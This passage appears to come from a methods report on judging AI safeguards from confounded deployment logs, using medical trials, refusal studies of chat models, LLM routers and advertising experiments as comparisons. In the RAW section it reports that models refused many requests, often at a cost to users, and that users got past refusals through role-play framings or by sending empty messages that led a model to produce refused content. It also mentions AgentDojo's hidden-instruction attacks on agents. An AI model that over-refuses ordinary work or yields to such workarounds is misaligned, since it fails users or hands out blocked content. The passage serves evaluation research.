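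### How good the risk adjustment must be

In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of patients on ventilators to measure how often imperfect severity scores lead to wrong conclusions. Sicker patients were more likely to receive the treatment. Under low confounding, a patient with a 15% risk of death had a 30% chance of treatment, and one with a 75% risk had a 60% chance. Under high confounding, those chances were 15% and 85%. The treatment either had no effect or multiplied the odds of death by 0.8 or 0.6.

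The researchers then adjusted for a severity score, which they made less accurate by adding random error to each patient's true risk. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

When the score had an AUROC of 0.70 and studies had 1,000 patients, about half the studies of a treatment with no effect found statistically significant harm under low confounding, and nearly 90% did under high confounding. A correct method would make this mistake about 5% of the time. With 10,000 patients, the error rate rose rapidly to 100% as the score got worse, because a larger sample makes a biased estimate look more certain. Helpful treatments could also look harmful. When the true odds ratio was 0.6, the average estimate rose above 1, the value that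 indicates no benefit, once the AUROC fell to 0.60 under low confounding or 0.70 under high confounding.

A score of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent these errors. But when the researchers changed the population so that most patients had a low risk of death and a few had a high risk, large studies with high confounding needed a score of 0.85. A deployment log resembles this second population. Routing in the invented log is also more closely tied to risk than treatment was in the simulation. Under high confounding, the odds of treatment were 32 times as high for the more severe patients as for the milder ones, while in the log high severity multiplies the odds of being routed to S by 76.

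The same measure can be calculated for different flags in the invented log, again with requests routed by their true severity. The two percentages for each flag are the share of high-severity requests it marks and the share of ordinary requests it marks.

| Severity information in the log | AUROC for harm | Adjusted rate, S | Adjusted rate, W | S relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3.24% | 0.42% | 7.6 |
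| Flag marks 80% and 5% | 0.75 | 1.86% | 0.58% | 3.2 |
| Flag marks 95% and 1% | 0.82 | 0.97% | 0.91% | 1.06 |
| Flag marks 99% and 1% | 0.83 | 0.70% | 0.94% | 0.75 |
| True severity | 0.84 | 0.59% | 1.18% | 0.50 |

With a flag that catches 95% of high-severity requests with only 1% false alarms, S still looks slightly worse than W. For comparison, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor caught 77.8% of risky prompts in a deliberately difficult test. The AUROC is also a poor guide to the remaining bias. It barely changes between the third row and the last, while the estimated effect goes from a small increase in harm to a halving of harm. Even true severity has an AUROC of only 0.84, because most high-severity requests cause no harm under either safeguard and some ordinary ones do.

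Sjoding and colleagues recommend that researchers report the AUROC of their severity score in the patients they studied. Scores for intensive care often reach 0.8 to 0.9 when first developed but only 0.7 to 0.8 in other hospitals' patients, and they can do worse in particular groups. A developer's risk score could work well over all traffic but poorly among flagged cybersecurity requests, so the analyst should measure the score's AUROC separately for each topic. The analyst can also calculate how strong any remaining confounding by unrecorded severity would have to be to reverse the result, as Psaty and colleagues did for blood pressure drugs.

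## What adjustment has found in logs of AI systems

Matching and weighting depend on finding similar requests that received different treatment. *RAW*, by Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics, looks for such requests in public logs of AI conversations to study whether a refusal makes users leave. Simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading, much as a naive comparison of safeguards would be, because models refuse risky prompts more often and people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the model replies.

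### Using chance refusals

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. If two conversations start with the same message and the model refuses in only one, chance determined which one, as it determines who gets the treatment in a randomised trial. Kireyev's method searches existing logs for this variation.

The logs come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M records a 2023 research demo where visitors could try many models, and WildChat records a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev used 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. Four of the models appear in two samples of traffic, which makes 19 samples, and he analysed each one separately.

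The treatment is a refusal in the model's first reply, as labelled by another language model. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message. The recorded features are an embedding of the user's first message and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation system. Both depend only on what the user wrote before the model replied. Kireyev kept only messages with a risk score above 0.01, because refusals were concentrated there.

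He estimated the effect on the treated in four ways. The simplest matched conversations on the risk score alone, and a stricter version also required the messages to be near-duplicates. The main estimate was doubly robust and used every conversation. The last repeated the main estimate using only messages whose estimated chance of refusal was between 10% and 90%. The main results include the 13 of 19 samples that had at least 500 refusals, enough overlap and a confidence interval no wider than 12 percentage points.

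One conversation from the paper illustrates the doubly robust calculation. A user asked GPT-4 Turbo to write an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which the heroine hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused, and the user left. The outcome model had predicted a 29% chance that the user would continue after an answer, so this conversation counts as −0.29. Dividing by the share of all conversations with a refusal (16.3%) gives −1.80. The same message appears ten times in the sample. GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. After the answer, the user also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. This suggests that the predictions for such messages are too high, so the answered copy contributes a correction of +2.24. The average contribution over all 36,410 conversations is −0.134, so refusals reduced continuation by 13.4 percentage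 points.

The example also shows that the propensities can be rough. The propensity model estimated a 56% and a 50% chance of refusal for the two copies, although GPT-4 Turbo refused this message nine times out of ten. With a propensity of 90%, the answered copy would have counted about nine times as much. Ten conversations are too few to tell whether 90% or the model's estimates are closer to the truth. The paper's methods section gives the formula for the average effect, but the worked example uses the formula for the effect on the treated and reproduces the published result.

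### How much the raw gap shrank

Koala-13b's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the doubly robust estimate of the effect is −3.1 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. By the bias identity, selection accounts for about 18 of the 21 points. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the adjusted estimate is still −17.4 points. Kireyev writes in the main text that adjustment moved the GPT-4 figures far less than Koala's, but an appendix lists the same GPT-4 models among those with the largest changes, so it is unclear how far adjustment moved them.

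The table gives the effect of a refusal on the share of users who continue, in percentage points. "Risky" samples deliberately include more messages with a raised risk score.

| Model | Sample | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Near-duplicate matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 |
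| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −6.2 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 |
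| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −0.1 |
| Llama-13b, no chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +7.0 |

Seven of the 13 estimates show statistically significant losses, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six are compatible with no effect, but some are also compatible with a large one. For example, the interval for GPT-4o mini on risky traffic includes a loss of 11.5 points.

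The two methods' estimates usually agree fairly well, differing by a median of 1.2 points. Koala-13b is an exception. Matching on near-duplicates reduces its raw gap only to −10.6, so the larger reduction to −3 depends partly on the method. The two estimates may also describe different conversations, because matching uses only messages that have a close counterpart. For the March 2023 GPT-4, matching found only 330 pairs.

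Matching on the risk score alone gave the most extreme results. For Vicuna-33b, it estimated a loss of 32.8 points, while the doubly robust estimate was 11.9. In a sample from Vicuna-13b, it paired a request for Python code "to destroy world" with a medical exam question about a compressed facial nerve, because both had a risk score of about 0.012.

Some of the differences between samples are uncertain. GPT-4o's estimated negative effect is 2.6 times as large on general traffic as on risky traffic, and Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who the users are. This is plausible, but the intervals overlap, and if the two samples are independent, the difference of 4.7 points is not statistically significant. The effect also shrank from −17.4 to −9.8 across three versions of GPT-4, but this could be due to chance, and each version had different users.

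### When a model refuses too often

Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky messages, leaving 757 answered conversations to compare with 1,608 refused ones. Nearly half the messages had an estimated chance of refusal above 90%. The raw gap was about −16 points, and the doubly robust estimate was −24.5, with an interval from −36.1 to −12.9. When Kireyev dropped messages with a very high or very low chance of refusal, the estimate was −18.0. He attributes the larger estimate to extrapolation, since the outcome model was used to predict how users would react to answers that Llama almost never gave. He excluded this sample from the main results because the interval was too wide.

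Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, shows the same pattern with less data. Its raw gap of −11 points widened to −25.1 after adjustment, then shrank to −12.6 when Kireyev dropped the extreme messages. Adjustment can therefore change an estimate substantially for reasons that have little to do with removing bias. Kireyev observes that the models whose refusals an operator most wants to evaluate may be the hardest to study this way. A safeguard would be similarly hard to study if a router sent it nearly every dangerous request.

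### How far the sampling argument holds

The recorded features predicted refusals well, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.95 in the nine WildChat samples in the main results. Only some messages, therefore, could plausibly have been either refused or answered, and for the rest the estimate depends on the outcome model. Dropping the most predictable messages partly tests this dependence, and it barely changed the estimates for the three GPT-4 versions, which became −14.8, −14.4 and −10.8.

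Near-duplicate messages can also differ in ways that matter. In one matched pair, Vicuna-13b refused a request for "something bad" to say when cursing at neighbours but answered a request for "something harmful" to say when destroying someone's house. The wording may have been the reason, so Kireyev repeated the matching with only almost identical messages. The estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo barely changed, from −11.9 to −11.7. The January 2024 estimate went from −3.8 to −3.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

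The argument is harder to apply to routers. In *RAW*, the treatment is the model's own refusal, which varies because of sampling. A classifier with a fixed threshold normally doesn't vary in this way. If a router's second stage is a language model, its verdicts might vary between runs, and a developer could use that variation if the log recorded it. But Kireyev compares a refusal with an answer from the same model, whereas a fallback answer comes from a different model.

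Repeat users also complicate the comparison. In the three largest samples, 77% to 84% of the near-duplicate pairs came from a single IP address. In one pair, someone sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which it refused, and continued the one in which it answered. If the second conversation was a retry, the comparison would count the user as having given up when they had only opened a new chat.

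Kireyev tested whether the estimated drop in continuation after a refusal came from comparing users with themselves. He matched each refused message with the closest answered message from a different IP address. The drop grew from 11.9 to 27.6 points for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and from 3.8 to 10.1 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the apparent gain in continuation shrank from 7.0 to 1.9 points. Comparing users with themselves therefore does not seem to have caused the drop in the GPT-4 samples. But the new pairs are less alike, so differences between the messages may explain part of the change. The test also still counts someone who opens a new chat after a refusal as having left. Kireyev says that he measures departures within a conversation, not the loss of customers. WildChat includes timestamps and scrambled IP addresses, so an analyst could check how often people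 came back within an hour of a refusal.

Repeat users also make the results less precise, and Kireyev's confidence intervals allow for this. If he had treated every conversation as independent, he would have reported nine significant losses instead of seven, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain would also have been significant.

### Continued use is not harm

The outcome in *RAW* does not distinguish frustrated customers who leave after a refusal from attackers who leave because they have given up. Kireyev had a language model classify the messages from users who stayed after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for instance by asking the model to play a character without rules. Only 6.5% of messages that followed an answer used such tactics. He concludes that refusals reduce satisfied use more than his estimates suggest.

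A developer who measures harm by grading only the first reply would credit a refusal with preventing harm that occurs after one of these retries. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the model frequently then produced the content it had refused.

### Further checks and remaining doubts

Kireyev repeated the analysis with refusal labels from a second classifier, WildGuard. Six of the seven significant negative estimates remained significant, although the new confidence intervals did not account for repeat users. Vicuna-13b's estimate shrank from −7.1 to −1.8. In one GPT-4o mini sample, WildGuard's labels did not match 82% of the original refusal labels, perhaps because the model often declined part of a request and helped with the rest.

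Changes over time had little effect on the estimates. Adding the date to the recorded features moved the estimates for the three largest samples by at most 0.13 points, even though GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate in one sample rose from 8.4% to 25.4% between November 2023 and March 2024.

Hidden differences between messages are harder to rule out, because the four methods use the same recorded features and could agree while all missing the same factor. Kireyev calculates that in six of the 13 samples, an unrecorded factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within matched pairs to overturn the result. But three of the six reach that threshold only when he matches on the risk score alone, the method that produced the facial-nerve pair. For two of those three, the main estimate is compatible with no effect.

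The models are also old. The newest in the main results, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, and most of the others are from 2023 or 2024. Newer systems may redirect a flagged request instead of refusing it, and users may react differently. Kireyev adds that both platforms attracted enthusiasts and testers, and advises against applying his figures to consumer products.

### Simulated logs with known answers

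Researchers can't use real logs to confirm whether an adjusted estimate is right, because each conversation has only one first reply. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, avoided this problem by making logs from two benchmarks in which every model had answered every prompt. They kept one model's result for each prompt and hid the rest. They trained a router on these partial records to balance accuracy against cost, then tested its choices against the complete results. The benchmarks were RouterBench, which covers 11 models, and SPROUT, which covers 13 models and has 44,241 prompts.

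They introduced confounding by making a model more likely to appear in the log for prompts it answered well. If answers are scored 0 or 1, a model that gets a prompt right is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that gets it wrong. A router trained on this kind of log without correction could overestimate weak models, because the log over-represents their successes.

Their method makes a doubly robust estimate of how well each model would have done on each prompt, then trains the router to minimise regret, the estimated loss from not choosing the best model. The table gives results on SPROUT, where the score is accuracy in per cent minus a penalty for cost.

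| Training method | No cost penalty | Medium penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for selection | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| Separate outcome model for each LLM | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Corrected version of an existing neural router | 83.5 | 48.9 | 34.7 |
| Regret minimisation | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| Complete results for every model | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |

Regret minimisation came within two points of a router trained on the complete results, and it beat the uncorrected router by 18 points when there was no cost penalty. But fitting a separate outcome model for each LLM was enough to gain 16 of those points, apparently without any propensity weighting. Correction also did not always help, since the corrected neural router did worse than the uncorrected one when cost was given more weight.

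The simulated confounding was also mild compared with routing by severity. On SPROUT, every model had roughly a 3% to 18% chance of being chosen for any prompt, a much narrower range than in the invented log, so overlap was never a problem. The simulation was harder in one respect, because selection depended on each model's actual accuracy on a prompt. The recorded embedding captures that accuracy only partly, so the simulated logs broke the assumption that the recorded features explain the routing. The method did well despite this hidden confounding, but the test measured accuracy rather than harm and doesn't show how the method would handle stronger confounding.

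### New kinds of request

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, examine routers that choose a model to reduce harm. They also report a real comparison of defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When they pooled all the runs, one defence seemed to raise the rate of harm to 41.7%. But the defended runs faced only one family of attacks, while the undefended runs faced all fifteen. Within that one family, every defence reduced harm, and the strongest cut GPT-4o's rate from 47.7% to 6.8%. The adjustment was easy because the attack family had been recorded.

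Bhatti and Vaddina's main question is whether a safety router does better than sending every request to the safest single model. The answer depends on how they choose that model. An evaluator can pick it in hindsight from the test results, but a developer has to pick it in advance. They compared the two choices on HELM Safety, using 393 harmful requests and 44 models.

When the test requests were of the same kinds as the training requests, choosing a model in hindsight rather than in advance made little difference. With two models to choose from, it lowered the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points. When the test requests came from categories absent from the training data, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. With all 44 models and new categories, the router had a harm rate of 8.2%, compared with zero for the model chosen in hindsight and 11.3% for the model chosen in advance. Whether the router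 appears to succeed therefore depends on the baseline. Its modest improvement over the model chosen in advance did not come from routing individual requests, because after tuning it sent every request in a test group to one model.

Harm was also harder to predict when the traffic changed. A model that predicted harm from the text of a request had an AUROC of 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones. A developer who checked a risk score only on familiar requests could therefore overestimate how well adjusting for it would correct a comparison after a new type of attack appeared.

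Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven safety datasets for a larger hindsight advantage under changed traffic, and only three met the criterion they had set in advance. The effect was large only on the HELM data, where it depended heavily on copyright requests. Without those requests, the extra advantage of hindsight on new categories fell from 4.1 points to 1.1.

### A different grader

HELM Safety includes verdicts from two automated graders on the same answers, and the verdicts matched for 82.8% of the answers. The graders' overall rankings of the 44 models were similar, but they ranked different models first and had only three models in common in their top fives. On a separate test of whether models refuse harmless requests, their top fives had only one model in common.

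The choice of grader also changed the effect of hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either grader flagged it. With all 44 models and new categories, this gave hindsight an advantage of 11.3 points. When they used only the GPT-based grader's verdicts on the same answers, the advantage was 1.2 points.

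## Checking adjusted estimates against randomised trials

A developer who adjusts a deployment log for recorded risk can't check the adjusted estimate from the log alone. Researchers in medicine and online advertising can sometimes check theirs against a randomised trial that addressed the same question. In these comparisons, adjustment usually moved the estimate towards the trial's result, but often not nearly far enough, and occasionally the adjusted estimate still showed an effect in the wrong direction.

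### Digoxin

Digoxin is an old drug for heart failure. The DIG trial (1997) randomly assigned 6,800 patients to digoxin or a placebo and followed them for 37 months on average. According to *Digoxin Revisited*, 34.8% of the digoxin group and 35.1% of the placebo group died, a risk ratio of 0.99. Digoxin did reduce the share of patients who went to hospital with worsening heart failure, from 34.7% on placebo to 26.8%.

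Many observational studies nevertheless linked digoxin with more deaths. In 2015 Ziff and colleagues reviewed 52 studies covering 612,845 patients. *Failure of current digoxin monitoring for toxicity* quotes their pooled results for each type of analysis:

| Type of analysis | Risk of death with digoxin, relative to control |
|---|---|
| Observational, unadjusted | 1.76 |
| Observational, adjusted | 1.61 |
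| Observational, matched on propensity | 1.18 |
| Randomised trials | 0.99 |

The excess risk in the matched studies is about a quarter of that in the unadjusted analyses. The rows cover different studies and patients, so better methods may not explain all of the improvement. Even the matched studies would have misled a doctor, because their confidence interval (1.09 to 1.26) excludes the trials' result.

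Aguirre Dávila, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Digoxin–mortality*, looked for the reason in the DIG trial. Some patients were already taking digoxin when they joined, so the researchers could compare them with the other patients, as an observational study would. The earlier users had higher risks of death and hospital admission, which their recorded characteristics didn't fully explain. The higher risk persisted among earlier users assigned to placebo, with a hazard ratio of 1.24. The researchers conclude that a digoxin prescription is a sign of more severe disease. Because the trial had recorded its patients' condition in detail, they doubt that adjustment based on insurance records or registries could work better.

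Earlier users who got the placebo had to stop taking digoxin, which may have harmed some of them. But earlier users as a whole had a higher risk, so withdrawal is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The comparison among placebo patients comes close to measuring the selection term from the bias identity, because everyone in it received the same treatment and the groups differed in what their doctors had previously chosen. A developer could make a similar comparison by giving W to a random sample of requests and recording which ones the router would have sent to S. In the invented log, those requests would have a harm rate 6.05 percentage points higher than the others. The developer could then see how much of that gap each adjustment method removed.

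Observational studies of some other heart failure drugs agreed better with trials. In *Association is not causation*, 16 of 18 analyses of beta-blockers in patients with weakened pumping function agreed with the trials. For digoxin in mixed groups of patients, seven of 16 estimates showed higher mortality, seven were neutral and two showed lower mortality. The agreement on beta-blockers is weaker evidence than it looks, because confounding could have pushed the estimates in the same direction as the true effect. Beta-blockers do reduce deaths in these patients, and doctors may also have avoided giving them to the frailest.

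### Insurance records and 32 drug trials

Digoxin might be an unusually hard case. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested a wider range of treatments by trying to reproduce 32 drug trials using three databases of insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The researchers chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders they could find in the claims. For each trial, they registered a protocol before comparing outcomes, selected people who had just started one of two treatments, and matched them on propensity scores using more than 100 characteristics.

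The table shows results for six of the trials. A ratio below 1 means the treatment under study had fewer bad outcomes than the comparator.

| Trial | Subject | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
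| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

The paper gives usable ratios for 29 of the 32 trials. Adjustment moved the estimate closer to the trial's result in 21 of them and farther away in seven, with one unchanged. The median gap between the claims estimate and the trial's result fell from about 31% to 13%. The unadjusted estimates already used a carefully chosen comparator and starting point, so a cruder comparison might have been farther from the trial results before adjustment.

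Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, and 66% of the adjusted estimates fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. For the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell inside the interval. For the other 16, these figures were 0.53 and 50%. The researchers classified the trials this way after the main analysis, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of close copying.

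Some of the gaps probably came from hidden confounding. Nobody takes a placebo in routine care, so the researchers replaced SAVOR-TIMI's placebo group with people starting another drug that was not expected to affect the outcome. That drug belonged to a much cheaper class. People who get an expensive new drug may be richer and healthier, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth.

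Other gaps arose because the trial and the database study measured different effects. Patients in IMPACT had to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they were assigned a new one, and stopping can itself cause a temporary worsening. Patients in the claims data didn't have to stop. The database estimate was statistically significant in the wrong direction, but better adjustment for severity wouldn't necessarily have fixed it. A developer could make a similar mistake by comparing a trial that put whole accounts under S with a log in which S handled single messages.

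Chance also matters, because a trial's result is itself an estimate. EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE tested the same drug on different kinds of blood clot. Their ratios were 0.68 and 1.12, both with wide confidence intervals, while the corresponding database estimates were 0.75 and 0.67.

### Later comparisons and hindsight

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, found less favourable results. It collected 106 pairs of results from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the observational study copied the trial closely. On average, the observational ratios were only 3% lower than the trials' ratios, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For a developer with one log, the error in an individual estimate matters more, and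 about 40% of the estimates were off by at least 20%.

*Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found the same pattern across 29 earlier reviews. The median difference was small, but the paper classed the difference as extreme in 43.2% of the comparisons.

These comparisons may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because in most of them the researchers already knew the trial's result. Wang and colleagues warn that some researchers may have left disappointing emulations unpublished. They cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to markedly overestimate treatment benefits.

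The RCT-DUPLICATE team therefore also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Slides from the Margolis Institute's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) compare six of these predictions with trial results, some of them interim. Four were close enough that chance could explain the difference. The best result was for SOUL, a trial of a diabetes drug, where adjustment moved the ratio from 0.54 to 0.85 and the trial's ratio was 0.86. For COBRRA-VTE, which compared treatments for blood clots, the team predicted 0.67 and the trial's ratio was 0.44, even though the team had judged that it closely copied the trial's design.

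Adjustment is more likely to work in these medical comparisons than in many safeguard logs. The researchers rejected trials for which they couldn't find enough similar patients, and most of the remaining trials compared two active drugs that doctors might reasonably choose between. A router that assigns safeguards largely by severity leaves far fewer comparable requests.

### Facebook's advertising logs

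Advertising platforms resemble AI developers more closely, because an automated system decides who gets the treatment and the company keeps detailed logs. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomised experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment had a control group that could not be shown the campaign's ads. Comparing against this group gave the true "lift", the percentage by which the ads increased actions such as purchases among the people who saw them.

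The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover the lift from the test group alone. They compared users who had seen the ad, about 77% of the typical test group, with those who hadn't. This comparison is confounded because Facebook tends to show ads to people it expects to respond, and some of them would have bought the product anyway.

To correct for this, they used more than 5,000 features of each user, including interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of how the user would respond. One method grouped users by propensity, and the other was double machine learning, which is closely related to the doubly robust estimator described earlier. Both used deep learning.

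| Type of action | Median lift in experiments | Double machine learning | Grouping by propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late actions such as purchases, the median estimate from even the better method was nearly five times the median from the experiments. The estimates were more accurate when a smaller share of users had seen the ad, because this left more users who hadn't seen it for comparison. They were also more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

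Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the data. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, using information that it updates continuously. It doesn't normally keep the full information from each auction, so the researchers had thousands of facts about a user but not the exact values that decided whether the ad appeared. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that did recover an experimental result from observational data. Tunuguntla had built a bidding system and could record the details of each bid.

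Another Facebook study had more success with ordinary user data. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017), Dean Eckles and Eytan Bakshy examined whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it too. Friends have similar tastes, so they may share the same link without influencing each other. The unadjusted estimate was about four times the one from a large randomised experiment, and adjusting for demographics barely reduced the gap. But adjusting for closely related past behaviour, such as sharing links from the same website, removed about nine tenths of the bias. Adding thousands of other past behaviours made the estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

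Adjusting for past sharing worked well because past sharing captured the tastes that friends had in common. An account's history of risky requests might help in the same way in a safeguard log, but it would help little with a new account or a new kind of attack. Eckles and Bakshy similarly caution against relying on their result for rare or new behaviours.

### Why some adjustments worked

Adjustment worked better in these studies when the records contained the reasons for the treatment, or something that closely tracked them. The number of features doesn't explain the difference, since RCT-DUPLICATE often came close to the trial results with little more than 100, while Gordon and colleagues failed with 5,000.

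A safeguard log could resemble any of these cases. If human reviewers escalate accounts because something seems wrong, the log has the same weakness as the digoxin data. If an automatic router uses a score that the developer later replaces with a summary or a newer version, the log is more like the Facebook data. A developer who stores the router's exact score and inputs at each decision knows more about how treatments were chosen than the researchers did in most of these studies.

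Adjustment needs overlap as well as complete records, meaning that similar cases must sometimes get different treatments. Doctors differ in habits and opinions, so two similar patients can get different drugs for reasons unrelated to their prognosis, but a router with a fixed rule provides no such variation. The successful studies had good records, and treatment in them varied enough for reasons other than the patients' or users' own risk.

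### How strong hidden severity would have to be

Without a trial, an analyst can still calculate how much hidden severity would overturn a result. For matched pairs, the usual tool is a bound proposed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. With no hidden severity, each request in a pair was equally likely to be the one sent to S. The analyst supposes that a hidden factor multiplied the odds for one of them by up to some number, Γ (gamma). If Γ is 3, one request could have had a 75% chance of being the one sent to S. The analyst raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant in the worst case. Kireyev did this kind of calculation for *RAW* to find how much an unrecorded factor would have to change the odds of refusal.

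Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a simpler measure, the E-value, in 2017. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is:

> E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

A hidden factor could explain the whole result if, after adjustment for the recorded features, the risk ratios linking it to the treatment and to the outcome were both at least this large. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger to explain the result.

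The propensity-matched studies of digoxin had a pooled risk ratio of 1.18, which gives an E-value of 1.18 + √(1.18 × 0.18), or about 1.6. If digoxin had no effect on mortality, an unmeasured sign of severity could still produce this risk ratio if it were 1.6 times as common among digoxin users and associated with 1.6 times the risk of death. That is modest confounding for a drug that doctors gave to sicker patients.

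E-values can mislead when routing follows risk closely. In the invented log, adjusting for only a noisy flag left S with 3.2 times the harm rate of W. The E-value for that ratio is about 5.9, which might reassure someone used to medical studies. But among the unflagged requests, high severity was about 55 times as common under S as under W, and it multiplied the risk of harm by 50. This hidden severity was easily strong enough to make S appear to triple harm when it actually halves it. An E-value is only useful alongside a realistic estimate of how strongly the router sorts requests by severity.

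Hidden severity usually makes S look worse than it is, because the riskier requests go to S. If S still looks better than W after adjustment, this bias can't explain its advantage. To dismiss the result, a critic would have to argue that the riskier requests went to W, perhaps because attackers had disguised them.

### Negative controls

Sensitivity calculations show how much hidden severity would matter, but not whether it is present. To look for signs of it, analysts can repeat the analysis with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If the adjusted groups still differ on that outcome, they probably weren't comparable.

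A developer could check the adjustment using something that happened before the routing, such as whether the account had broken the rules in the previous week. Suppose that in the invented log this is true for 20% of high-severity requests and 1% of ordinary ones. Adjusting for true severity gives a rate of 2.9% under both safeguards, but adjusting for the noisy flag gives 7.8% under S and 1.7% under W. S can't have caused rule-breaking that came before the routing, so the difference shows that the second adjustment failed. The check only works if the developer leaves earlier rule-breaking out of the adjustment, even though it might be a useful feature to include.

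Wang and Schneeweiss tested 35 control outcomes in RCT-DUPLICATE. Some were known effects of the drugs, and others were outcomes the drugs shouldn't have affected. For example, people starting one of two drugs that prevent blood clots had 17% fewer hospital admissions for pneumonia than those starting the other. The drugs shouldn't differ in this way, so the first group may have been healthier to begin with.

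Of the controls, 83% gave the expected result, but they predicted the accuracy of the main estimates poorly. Of the six emulations with a failed control, five still agreed strongly with the trial. The emulations of PARADIGM-HF, IMPACT and a third trial, POET-COPD, met none of the project's three criteria for agreement, although their controls had given the expected results. This is partly because a control outcome can't show that a database study and a trial are estimating different effects. It also detects hidden severity only if that severity affects the control outcome. For example, if the control outcome is a user's violations in the previous week, it would not detect a carefully planned first attack.

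### Carrying a correction from one trial to another question

A developer who can run one randomised trial might use it to correct estimates elsewhere. The RCT-DUPLICATE team calls its version of this approach "benchmark, expand, calibrate". They first reproduce a completed trial using their database and measure the gap between the two results. They then study a related question with the same data and methods, and check how the answer would change if there were a similar gap.

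In an invented example, S has 0.5 times the harm rate of W in a trial on cybersecurity requests, while the adjusted log gives 0.8 for the same kind of request. The log's ratio is too high by a factor of 1.6. If the adjusted ratio for biology requests is 0.9, dividing by 1.6 gives a corrected ratio of about 0.56. In practice, the team is more cautious, treating the gap as a range of possible values and allowing for the precision of each study.

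The correction relies on the two gaps being similar, which the Margolis Institute slides call an untestable assumption. The assumption is more plausible for a small change, such as from hip replacement to knee replacement with the same drugs, than for a new group of patients and a new comparator. On Fable 5, different classifiers flag cybersecurity and biology requests, which then go to different fallback models, so applying a correction from one to the other would be a fairly large extrapolation.

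### Asking the decision-maker to compare cases

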